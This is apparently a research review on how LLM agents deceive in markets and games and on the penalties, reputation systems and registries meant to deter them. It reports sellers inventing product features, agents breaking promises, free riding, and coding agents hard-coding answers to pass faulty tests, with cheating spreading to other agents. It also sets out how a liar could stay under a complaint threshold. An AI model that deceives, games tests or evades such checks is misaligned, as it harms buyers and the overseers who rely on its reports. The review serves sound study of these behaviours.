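In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over cheap household goods, rewarding it for profit. Buyer and seller each had a private price limit, and any price between the two limits left both better off. After training as a seller, the model raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent of the gap between the limits, depending on the training method. Its honesty, which another model rated on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by up to 0.72 points. With the method that raised prices most, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost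 money on average.

However, the lies may not have produced the seller's profit. When the researchers removed all messages and left only price offers, the trained seller still got higher prices, though it closed far fewer deals. A model trained as a buyer lost almost all of its price advantage without messages, so its gains depended on what it wrote. Five untrained models also misled their partners when they were the better-informed side, but they got the smaller share of the gains in those deals.

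Training for a company's benefit does not always increase lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test that first checks that a customer-service agent knows what a customer is owed, then gives it a business reason to deny it. Some of the 18 models tested rarely lied, while others lied in several kinds of business. No reward that favoured the company raised a model's rate of lying by more than chance could explain, and training for honesty reduced it. More capable sellers are not necessarily less honest, either. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 models running competing vending-machine businesses. The models that earned most when running such a business alone did not send more false or manipulative emails than the rest.

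A seller can also learn to lie without any training, by thinking about why it lost. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents competed for contracts from a client that saw only what they wrote. Each agent then reviewed one bidding session and revised its own instructions. GPT-5's share of contracts rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its statements containing a deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Its instructions had neither permitted nor forbidden deception. All six models in the study won more and deceived more after this reflection, because the client kept choosing bids it could not check.

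### How the penalty works

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for marketplaces that cannot check sellers' claims themselves. Such a marketplace may be unable to tell whether a product is organic, but it can count complaints. However, some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

In the simulation, *H* stands for the share of a seller's buyers that it misleads. It is the seller's fabrication rate multiplied by an exposure factor, which grows with reputation because trusted sellers reach more buyers. Apart from random variation, the complaint rate *D* is

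*D* = *p*<sub>det</sub> × *H* + *p*<sub>false</sub> × (1 − *H*),

where *p*<sub>det</sub> is the probability that a misled buyer complains and *p*<sub>false</sub> the probability that a satisfied buyer does. If these are 30 and 5 per cent, a seller that misleads half of its buyers gets complaints from 17.5 per cent of them.

Every seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which appears as a rating of up to five stars. After each round, the marketplace lowers the reputation by

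*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

Here τ is the complaint rate up to which the marketplace applies no penalty, and max(0, *D* − τ) is the excess above τ, or zero if there is none. *c* sets the basic strength of the penalty, and λ sets how much harsher it becomes as reputation rises. Reputation also recovers by ρ(1 − *r*) each round, where ρ is the speed of recovery.

The forgiven band protects honest sellers, who receive only mistaken complaints. Yang and colleagues set τ at about 7.5 per cent, above the mistaken-complaint rate of 5 per cent.

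The penalty becomes more severe as a seller's reputation rises because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie brings fewer complaints. Under a flat rate, the most trusted sellers would have the least to fear from lying. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, which corresponds to an assumption that misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. They had to assume this figure because marketplace operators cannot tell which buyers a seller has misled.

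Take the seller with 17.5 per cent complaints, and suppose it has four stars (*r* = 0.8). With illustrative values of 0.5 for *c* and 0.2 for ρ, its penalty is

0.5 × (1 + 3.6 × 0.8) × (0.175 − 0.075) = 0.194.

It also recovers 0.04, so its reputation falls to about 0.65, or just over three stars. A one-star seller with the same complaint rate would lose only 0.086 before recovery. An honest seller with 5 per cent complaints loses nothing.

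A flat penalty, proportional to all complaints, would have to be 1.11 × *D* to take the same 0.194 from the four-star liar. That penalty would also take about 0.055 from every honest seller in each round. Honest sellers' reputations would settle at about 0.72, or 3.6 stars, where the loss equals the recovery.

### Fewer sales for liars

Yang and colleagues compared penalties in simulated markets with 30 sellers over five rounds. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the new penalty, compared with 91 per cent under a flat one. They kept 89 per cent when the new penalty had no forgiven band, and 96 per cent under three established ways of scoring complaints, including one based on a seller's whole history. The new penalty also had the lowest total of misled buyers and sales lost by honest sellers, whichever of the four models ran the sellers.

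The 100 per cent figure is partly a product of the design, because the researchers chose both the mistaken-complaint rate and a forgiven band above it. In a real market, complaint rates would vary more for small sellers. An honest seller with 20 sales in a round has a 26 per cent chance of at least two mistaken complaints, which would put it above the 7.5 per cent threshold. An honest seller with 1,000 sales would almost never cross that threshold.

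A lower rating can protect buyers through sorting, because fewer of them buy from the dishonest seller, even if it goes on lying. If a seller misleads 50 of its 100 customers and a lower rating halves its sales, it misleads only 25 with the same listing. This helps only if the customers it loses go to a more honest seller. If every seller runs on the same dishonest model, they will probably end up with another dishonest seller.

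The penalty takes no money from a seller and only reduces its future sales, so it is a form of partner choice in which the marketplace, rather than each buyer, decides how much a bad record counts. Because it affects only future sales, it cannot deter a seller that is about to quit or can return under a new name. eBay's ratings have the same limit, but a forfeitable deposit does not.

It also depends on buyers avoiding low-rated sellers. In Yang and colleagues' markets, a formula lowered demand for a seller as its reputation fell. But the GPT-4o buyers in Lei and colleagues' market bought every unit on offer, whatever the seller's rating. A marketplace with such buyers would have to penalize low-rated sellers itself, for example by leaving them out of its search results.

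### Whether the seller changes its listing

To find out whether the penalty makes sellers more honest, Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the same sellers over six rounds:

| Version | Can lying lower the seller's reputation? | Text added to the seller's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A neutral reminder |
| C | Yes | A neutral reminder |
| D | Yes | A note about the loss |

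The note in version D appeared only after a round in which the seller's reputation fell. It said that the fall in reputation and sales was due to whatever the seller had changed in its last listing, and told the seller to reverse that change. It did not mention honesty or false claims. The neutral reminder in version C asked the seller to review the organisation and wording of its listing. It was about as long as the note and appeared in the same rounds, so extra text or its timing could not explain any difference between C and D.

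The reminder alone changed the fabrication rate by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the penalty made almost no further difference, so sellers went on inventing features while their reputations and sales fell. Only the note reduced fabrication sharply. Without memory, though, sellers who stopped inventing features while their ratings were falling started again once their ratings had recovered.

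In another set of runs, the lesson stayed in the prompt after the first loss, and sellers remained more honest until the end. Fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in version B for Gemma and Llama, the two models that had lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. It remained at about 16 per cent for Gemma and 20 per cent for Llama.

### Why a loss may teach a seller nothing

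The yardstick assumes that a seller compares what a lie gains with what it loses. Yang and colleagues' sellers could do this because they saw their ratings and sales in every round and knew that sales depended on reputation. But the instructions did not mention that false claims lowered reputation, and they warned that leaving out a rival's attractive feature would lose buyers. A seller had six rounds to work out which of its claims had lowered its reputation.

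Other experiments suggest that language models often adapt slowly to results. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports tests in which models chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The models' estimated learning rates, which correspond to α in the Q-learning formula, were 0.09 to 0.22 when the options were equally good and 0.17 to 0.33 when one was better. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1 hardly adjusted its gambling to earlier outcomes, and suggests that models need explicit prompts to reflect.

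Learning can be fast, however. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), models faced a task whose correct answers switched without warning. Accuracy dropped to almost zero, but it recovered to about 80 per cent after a single error when the models could infer the new rule from the task's structure. A fall in a seller's rating is less informative than such an error, because it does not show which claim caused it.

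Explaining the penalty in advance was less effective than the note. When Yang and colleagues told sellers in every round that false claims led to complaints and lower sales, fabrication under the penalty stayed near 50 per cent, compared with 6 to 31 per cent with the note. These sellers often wrote that they should remove a claim to recover their sales, but they followed through much less often than sellers that received the note.

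Yang and colleagues conclude that sellers became honest out of self-interest. Their design can't rule out the simpler explanation that sellers were obeying the note, since no version gave them the note without a loss. The sellers had mostly been adding features, so reversing the last change would have removed false claims even if a seller was not trying to protect its sales. Yang and colleagues also mention that a reflection shown in every round made sellers honest even when lying brought no loss, which suggests that the text alone can make sellers honest.

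The marketplace controls only the penalty. The company running the seller controls the seller's prompt and memory, so it would have to decide to add the note. A company that is losing sales has a reason to add it, but could instead tell its agent to find lies that bring fewer complaints. The note can also lead an honest seller to remove a true feature if a few mistaken complaints push the seller over the threshold just after it adds that feature.

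### When complaints no longer identify liars

The forgiven band leaves room for a careful liar. Suppose a seller has full exposure, so that *H* equals its fabrication rate *f*. It avoids any penalty as long as its complaint rate stays at or below τ, which means

*f* ≤ (τ − *p*<sub>false</sub>)/(*p*<sub>det</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>).

If 30 per cent of misled buyers complain, as before, the limit is 0.025/0.25, or 10 per cent, so one in ten of the features the seller adds can be false without lowering its rating.

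The language models could not exploit the forgiven band well. When Yang and colleagues explained it to sellers and told them to stay just inside it, between 47 and 77 per cent of the features they added were false, and their reputations collapsed. They still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers, far more than the 2.3 per cent that a dishonest seller could mislead without penalty if it calculated perfectly. A more capable model might find the threshold more precisely, which would protect its reputation and also mislead fewer buyers.

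The scheme fails completely when few misled buyers complain. As *p*<sub>det</sub> falls towards τ, the permitted share of false claims rises, reaching 100 per cent when *p*<sub>det</sub> is 7.5 per cent. A seller can then invent every feature it adds, because mistaken complaints from satisfied customers could still explain its complaint rate. Raising *c* would not help, because it multiplies the excess of the complaint rate over τ, which is zero. Lowering τ would catch more liars but would also start to punish honest sellers.

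This is most likely with claims that buyers cannot test even after the sale, such as that cotton is organic. Better evidence has to come from outside the complaints. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace for software tools could publish records of what each tool returns in use, which is possible because the marketplace runs the tools itself.

The marketplace must also know how many complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues propose estimating this from the sellers with the fewest complaints, on the assumption that these are nearly honest. But if every seller misleads half of its buyers, they all have complaint rates of about 17.5 per cent, and the marketplace treats that as the rate of mistaken complaints. With the same 50 per cent margin as before, it forgives complaint rates of up to 26 per cent and penalises nobody. Using only the lowest complaint rates helps when a few honest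 sellers remain, but not when all the sellers run on models that invent most of the features they add.

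## Lying agents in pairs and in groups

Buyers in a market can switch sellers if one lies, but agents that share a task or a resource often have no other partner and can only change how they treat the liar. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied how well this response works when a liar has one partner and when it has three (*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*).

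All their agents ran on one small model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, and each had one of three dispositions. Neutral agents simply tried to earn as much as they could. Benevolent agents were told that they cared about the other side's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told that they cared more about their own payoff and could mislead others if they thought it would help.

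### Promises between two agents

In the first game, two agents played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the tit-for-tat example (5, 3, 1 and 0). They didn't know how many rounds there would be. After choosing a move, each agent wrote one sentence, which its partner read before the next round. The program reversed one move in ten at random, so a defection could be an accident. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

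Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents about 1 per cent, and benevolent agents none. Honest messages helped partners recover from accidents. After a round of mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without. In one game, an agent wrote that it was defecting but hoped both could cooperate from then on, and the pair soon resumed cooperating.

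Honest agents did not always cooperate, though. Even with messages, benevolent agents cooperated in only a third of rounds. The table shows what each type earned per round when messages were allowed.

| Agent | Neutral partner | Deceptive partner | Benevolent partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents earned less with any partner than the other two types would have, because their partners stopped believing them and defected too. Two deceptive agents averaged 1.45, only slightly more than the 1.29 that two agents always trying to defect would average through accidental cooperation.

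Tirapongprasert and colleagues then used these payoffs to calculate which type would survive in a large population. In their method, called replicator dynamics, a type's share of the population changes at the rate

share × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

If each type makes up a third of the population, neutral agents earn 1.91 on average, deceptive agents 1.59 and benevolent agents 1.97. The population's average is 1.82, so the deceptive share shrinks. It shrinks in every other mixture too, because deceptive agents earn the least against each type of partner.

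The outcome was less certain without messages. When the team recalculated the payoffs from 2,000 random resamplings of the games, a wholly deceptive population could resist small numbers of other types in 26 per cent of the resamplings. With messages, the deceptive type died out, and a wholly benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent.

This extinction happened only in the calculation. In the games, no agent changed its type, and the deceptive agents kept breaking promises even though honesty would have earned them more. The games therefore do not show that lower earnings deterred lying.

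Reading a deceptive agent's private reasoning would not have helped its partner, because a classifier trained on that text did no better than chance at telling which promises the agent meant to break. Another classifier, which used the model's internal activations, perfectly separated the promises the agent meant to break from those it meant to keep. But those activations came from when the model was stating its chosen move, and the comparison included only 25 rounds in which the agent had meant to keep its promise.

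### One liar among four

In the second game, four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, an agent could either harvest, which gave it an equal share of the apples with the other harvesters, or clean, which earned it nothing. Waste grew by 8 units a round, and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could keep it from building up. Above 15 units of waste the crop shrank, and at 100 nothing grew. The agents could see who had harvested and could read one another's messages.

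| Group | Messages | Lone agent earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | No | 4.03 | 1.72 |
| | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 |

A lone deceptive agent among benevolent ones earned nearly twice as much when the agents could send messages. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds with messages, up from 62 or 63 per cent without them. This increased the total harvest, but the deceptive agent's own harvest grew by more than the total did.

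A lone neutral agent, by contrast, earned more than twice as much as its benevolent companions without messages, but less than they did with messages. Neutral agents almost never pledged to clean and then harvested instead. Messages therefore helped the honest majority only when the newcomer told the truth.

Agents could not leave or expel anyone in either game, so both games test partner control. In a pair, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the liar and protects itself, since it earns 1 instead of 0 when the other defects. In the group, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a liar also hurts the other members.

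Suppose there are 12 apples, two honest agents clean, and the liar and a third honest agent harvest 6 each. If one cleaner starts harvesting in retaliation, the liar's share falls to 4, but so does the third agent's, and waste begins to grow by 4 units a round. If all three honest agents refuse to clean, waste grows by 8 units a round and destroys the whole crop by the thirteenth round, even if there was none at the start. The honest agents can easily catch the liar, because they see in every round that it harvested, but they have no way to penalize only the liar.

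The pair and group games also differed in their rules, their payoffs and whether messages were private or public, so differences in their results can't be attributed to group size alone. The researchers used prompts to give the agents their dispositions, so the experiment shows how agents fare against a persistent liar but doesn't measure how often liars would appear without such prompts.

A free-riding agent that has not been prompted to deceive may conform to its group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents decide how much to pay into a common fund. Copies of Alibaba's Qwen Plus, instructed to maximise their own earnings, paid nothing when they were grouped only with each other and could not communicate. When one Qwen agent joined four copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all five could exchange messages, the group's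 members paid something 99.5 per cent of the time, although they could not punish each other. Groups that contained both Qwen and xAI's Grok 3, which also tended to free-ride, did worse.

### Adding a penalty for free riders

A fine can target one member of a group, unlike refusing to clean. Researchers usually test fines in a public goods game like the one with the common fund. In a typical version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. Afterwards, players can spend 1 token to fine another player 3.

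In experiments with people, this option raised contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to 15. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave the same option to six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, and final contributions fell in all six, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. The misdirected punishment does not seem to have been revenge, because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next. The reinforcement learning agents in an earlier section also punished cooperators at first, but they had hundreds of episodes to learn whom to punish, while Teo's agents had ten rounds.

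The targeting results varied with the wording of the instructions. The program also counted any answer it could not parse as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. Qwen 2.5 is an old model family, and the largest version Teo tested has 32 billion parameters.

Other models rarely punished. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents decided in every round whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without that option. People in an earlier experiment with the same choice of groups punished more often than they rewarded, while every language model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always joined the group that allowed rewards and punishments. It hardly punished anyone, yet contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than people did.

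OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, contributed only 5.4 tokens and joined the group with sanctions 28 per cent of the time. It could avoid fines by choosing the other group. Any penalty that applies only to agents that opt in, such as the loss of a voluntary deposit, can be avoided in the same way.

### How large the penalty is and who imposes it

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, varied the size of the penalty. Their agents split restaurant bills equally, so each was tempted to order the expensive meal and have the others help pay for it. The researchers instructed each agent to follow one of four strategies. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. "Easy-going cooperators" ordered the cheap meal and never punished, while "cooperator-punishers"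 ordered it and punished those who did not. "Moralists" also punished agents that failed to punish, which removes the advantage of leaving punishment to others, known as second-order free riding.

After each meal, an agent compared its earnings with those of a randomly chosen agent and could copy that agent's strategy. It was more likely to copy if the other had earned more, with an 88 per cent chance when the other led by 2 units. Reluctant cooperators took over in both runs in which the researchers let the language model choose the size of the penalty, but disappeared in all four runs in which the penalty was three or six times what punishing cost the punisher.

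This fits the yardstick, but the study had only eight agents and ran each setting once, for ten meals. A three-to-one ratio is also not sufficient, because contributions fell under Teo's penalty, which had the same ratio. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues told their agents whom to punish and used a formula to determine when the agents changed strategy. The experiment therefore tested what happens when agents aim penalties correctly and successful strategies spread, both of which a real group would have to achieve on its own.

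Seyedin and colleagues gave the job of punishing to a manager. The manager saw what each agent contributed, while the others saw only the total, and it could spend up to 10 tokens a round to take away three times as many. In groups of Grok 3 agents, members contributed something in 16 per cent of decisions without a manager and in 100 per cent with one. For Qwen Plus, the share rose from zero to between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on how the group chose its manager.

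Much of this improvement probably came from messaging, because the agents could exchange messages in the games with a manager but not in the comparison games. In other games with messages but no manager, Grok contributed 95 per cent of the time and Qwen 62 per cent. These figures suggest that the manager added little to Grok's contributions and had no clear effect on Qwen's, although Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement got free riders to contribute.

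The manager did not make Qwen honest either. Depending on the type of manager, 13 to 33 per cent of Qwen's promises about contributions were false, compared with 20 per cent when it could send messages but had no manager. The manager could punish for any reason, but the rules did not tie the fine to a broken promise. An agent that promises 15 tokens and contributes 5 might receive the same fine as one that contributes 5 without promising anything, and then the false promise adds no risk. A warrant avoids this problem because it is tied to a particular claim.

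Three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, made no false promises when agents could see who had punished whom, but 2 to 4 per cent of their promises were false when punishment was anonymous. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each condition had only five runs and there is no estimate of the variation between runs.

Punishment can also waste the gains from cooperation. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models played a public goods game with punishment. Letting them send messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Every contribution increased the group's total, so the loss must have come from more punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou write that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

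When the researchers increased the return on the common fund, messages raised both contributions and earnings. However, at that return a contributor got back the full value of each token it put in, so contributing no longer required any sacrifice. The result shows messages help agents coordinate when their interests agree, but it provides little evidence about keeping free riders honest.

### Remembering who told the truth

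Agents that cannot leave a liar can still stop believing it if they remember its record. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested such a memory with 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The agents built up industry and weapons, which used up a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. Each turn, an agent could attack one of its neighbours, and it declared whether it would attack in the next turn, and whom.

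Of the agents' declarations, 44 per cent were false when they had no permission to lie and 65 per cent when they had explicit permission. Most of the false declarations were threats that the agent did not carry out, or announcements of one target followed by an attack on another. Only about 0.4 to 2 per cent were promises of peace followed by an attack. Some of the false declarations may not have been lies, since an agent could announce an attack and then change its mind after seeing that its target had grown stronger.

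In some runs, the agents also saw how often each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. The overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same, but agents broke promises of peace less often. The resource ran out in none of these runs, compared with 13 per cent of runs without the record, although agents attacked one another about as often. Reputation may therefore have discouraged the most harmful kind of lie without reducing the common kinds.

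It is unclear how much harm the common kinds of lie did. When agents were allowed to lie, false declarations rose by half, yet more agents survived and more of the resource remained at the end. By the yardstick used here, neighbours had little reason to punish an empty threat, because no attack followed.

### Cheating that spreads

A liar can harm others by showing them how to cheat, as well as by taking advantage of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An agent could submit a correct program, report the faulty test, or break the instructions and cheat by writing code that just returned the answer needed to pass the faulty test. Passing the tests signals that a program works, so an agent that cheats this way sends a false signal.

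Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven per cent of its agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Agents in teams cheated even without seeing a teammate do it first. A third of them cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

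Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had been penalised. This reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent.

A penalty for one agent should deter others if they expect the same treatment. But the record also included working code that passed a test no program could pass without cheating, so it showed the agents how to cheat as well as the penalty for it. The agents' only payoff was also having their work accepted, and the line about the penalty did not give its size.

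Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 per cent when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, so that a cheat is not accepted.

The habit could carry over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

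Vaid placed 256 agents in a network where each saw the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30 per cent of the agents were cheating, compared with 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

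Cutting a cheat's links to its neighbours might therefore protect agents that would otherwise copy it, even if the cheat never reforms. The experiment did not test this, because the agents could not change neighbours. Dropping a cheat after reading its code could also be too late, because the agent has already seen how it cheats.

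## Registries for AI agents: names, ratings and deposits

In most of these experiments, the program that ran the simulation kept track of each agent's identity. Agents from different companies that meet on the internet have no such program, so a buyer may not know whether a seller is new or has cheated others under a different name. Several groups are building registries to solve this problem. One of these registries, ERC-8004, has spread widely on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers keep jointly.

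*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard that proposes three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links to a description of it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings, and the Validation Registry stores the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

The first two registries have been running on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since 29 January 2026. The third exists mainly as a design. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed deployment of it by 13 May on the three networks with the most registrations and ratings. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey later updated with data to 1 September 2026, found activity only in the first two.

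Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to that date. By October, the count on ASPERN's data site, *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, had reached 941,317, but only 22 per cent of those registrations had a readable description. Many registered names don't belong to a working agent.

### One sale, from registration to validation

Suppose the storage seller from the earlier example uses these registries. When its operator registers it, the Identity Registry creates a token, a digital certificate of ownership that the operator can keep or sell. The token links to a file with the agent's name, its description and the internet addresses where buyers can reach it. The file may include a claim that the agent returns any stored file within a second, but nobody checks this.

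The buying agent reads the description and any ratings, then decides whether to deal. It pays through a separate system, because ERC-8004 does not handle payments. After timing the files, it can post a rating, made up of a number and up to two labels such as "uptime". It can attach proof of payment, but the registry does not require or check this proof. The buyer can later withdraw the rating, but it stays visible. Anyone can post a reply to the rating.

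If the Validation Registry were running, the seller could have its work checked. In the version of the standard on Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page, the agent's owner or operator must request the check and name the validator. The validator might run the job again or check a cryptographic proof, and it records a result from 0 to 100. A buyer that suspects a lie cannot request a check, and a seller that has lied has no reason to. The registry would therefore work like the companies that grade Pokémon cards. Honest sellers could ask for a check, and buyers could avoid sellers that had none.

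All three registries support partner choice by helping buyers decide whom to deal with, but none can take money from a liar. *ERC-8004* leaves penalties, including loss of a deposit, to whoever runs the validation. In the standard's forum discussion, one developer describes a program that puts a contested job through a dispute process and writes the outcome to the Validation and Reputation Registries. That warns later buyers, but a penalty would need another program that holds the seller's money and pays it out if the seller loses the dispute.

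Shen and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit for each registration, and Xiong and colleagues suggest one for reviewers.

| Part | Status | What it can do to a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Registry | In use | Lets buyers recognise it, if it keeps its name |
| Reputation Registry | In use | Lets buyers avoid it (choice) |
| Validation Registry | Specified, no activity found by September 2026 | Lets buyers avoid it if it has passed no checks (choice) |
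| Deposit from sellers | Proposed | Takes its money (control) |
| Deposit from reviewers | Proposed | Takes its money if it posts false ratings (control) |

### Ratings from a seller's own wallets

The Reputation Registry bars only an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. An owner can get around this by rating the agent from another wallet, a blockchain account that requires no proof of identity. An earlier version of the standard let buyers post a rating only with the seller's permission. That would have kept out strangers, but a seller could have given permission to its own wallets.

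False ratings are also very cheap. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, and the highest rating is 100, the number of top ratings it needs to raise its average to a target τ is

*n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ).

An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more top ratings to reach 90. On Base, one of the networks Xiong and colleagues studied, posting a rating typically costs $0.0027, so ten would cost less than three cents. The median agent there needed only one top rating to pass 90, and had received about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it.

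The registry does not limit ratings to 100, so a rival can do even more damage. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Some users also record dollars of revenue or response times in the same field as ratings, so a simple average may be meaningless.

The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's ratings, and buyers are meant to select reviewers they trust. Xiong and colleagues point out that the services meant to identify such reviewers do not yet exist. To estimate how many ratings came from coordinated groups, they traced the wallet that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared the same one.

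| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

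A shared source of money does not prove that one person controls the wallets, since a company could fund wallets for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups of wallets also moved from agent to agent, posting the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all the ratings. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether any of this led buyers to choose badly.

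They recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting how much each reviewer or group can count, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Proof of payment alone would not be enough, because a seller can buy from itself through a second wallet, get its money back and lose only the transaction fee. Requiring a deposit from reviewers would make false ratings more expensive, but someone would still have to decide which ratings were false.

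### What free names cost honest newcomers

A seller with bad ratings can also register again under a new name, as most of Lei and colleagues' language-model sellers said they would. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that this freedom leaves honest newcomers worse off.

In their model, many players meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but a player can take a new name for free and then look like any other newcomer.

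If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just cheated. But when new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer, so Friedman and Resnick have newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects against it with some probability *q*.

The size of the dues follows from what a cheat gains and loses. The arithmetic here leaves out mistakes, which the full model includes. Cheating gains a player 1. If the player is still around in the next round, which has probability 1 − α, it has to play that round as a newcomer. It loses 2 whenever an established partner defects against it, and it misses the chance to take an extra 1 from a newcomer. On average these add up to *q*(2 − α), so cheating does not pay if

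(1 − α)(2 − α)*q* ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. A newcomer then earns slightly less than 0 in its first round, instead of 1. It recovers about half of that loss later by exploiting other newcomers. No player gains the rest, which is about 0.53 over an average stay of ten rounds.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one that transfers earnings from newcomers to established players. This transfer is the least wasteful way to discourage players from starting again, because in the opening phase described earlier both partners lose. Limiting the transfer to rounds that follow cheating would spare newcomers very little, since in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every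 round.

The proof assumes that records are accurate. If agents can buy a good record for a few cents, a returning cheat can skip the dues, while an honest newcomer that refuses to buy ratings still owes them.

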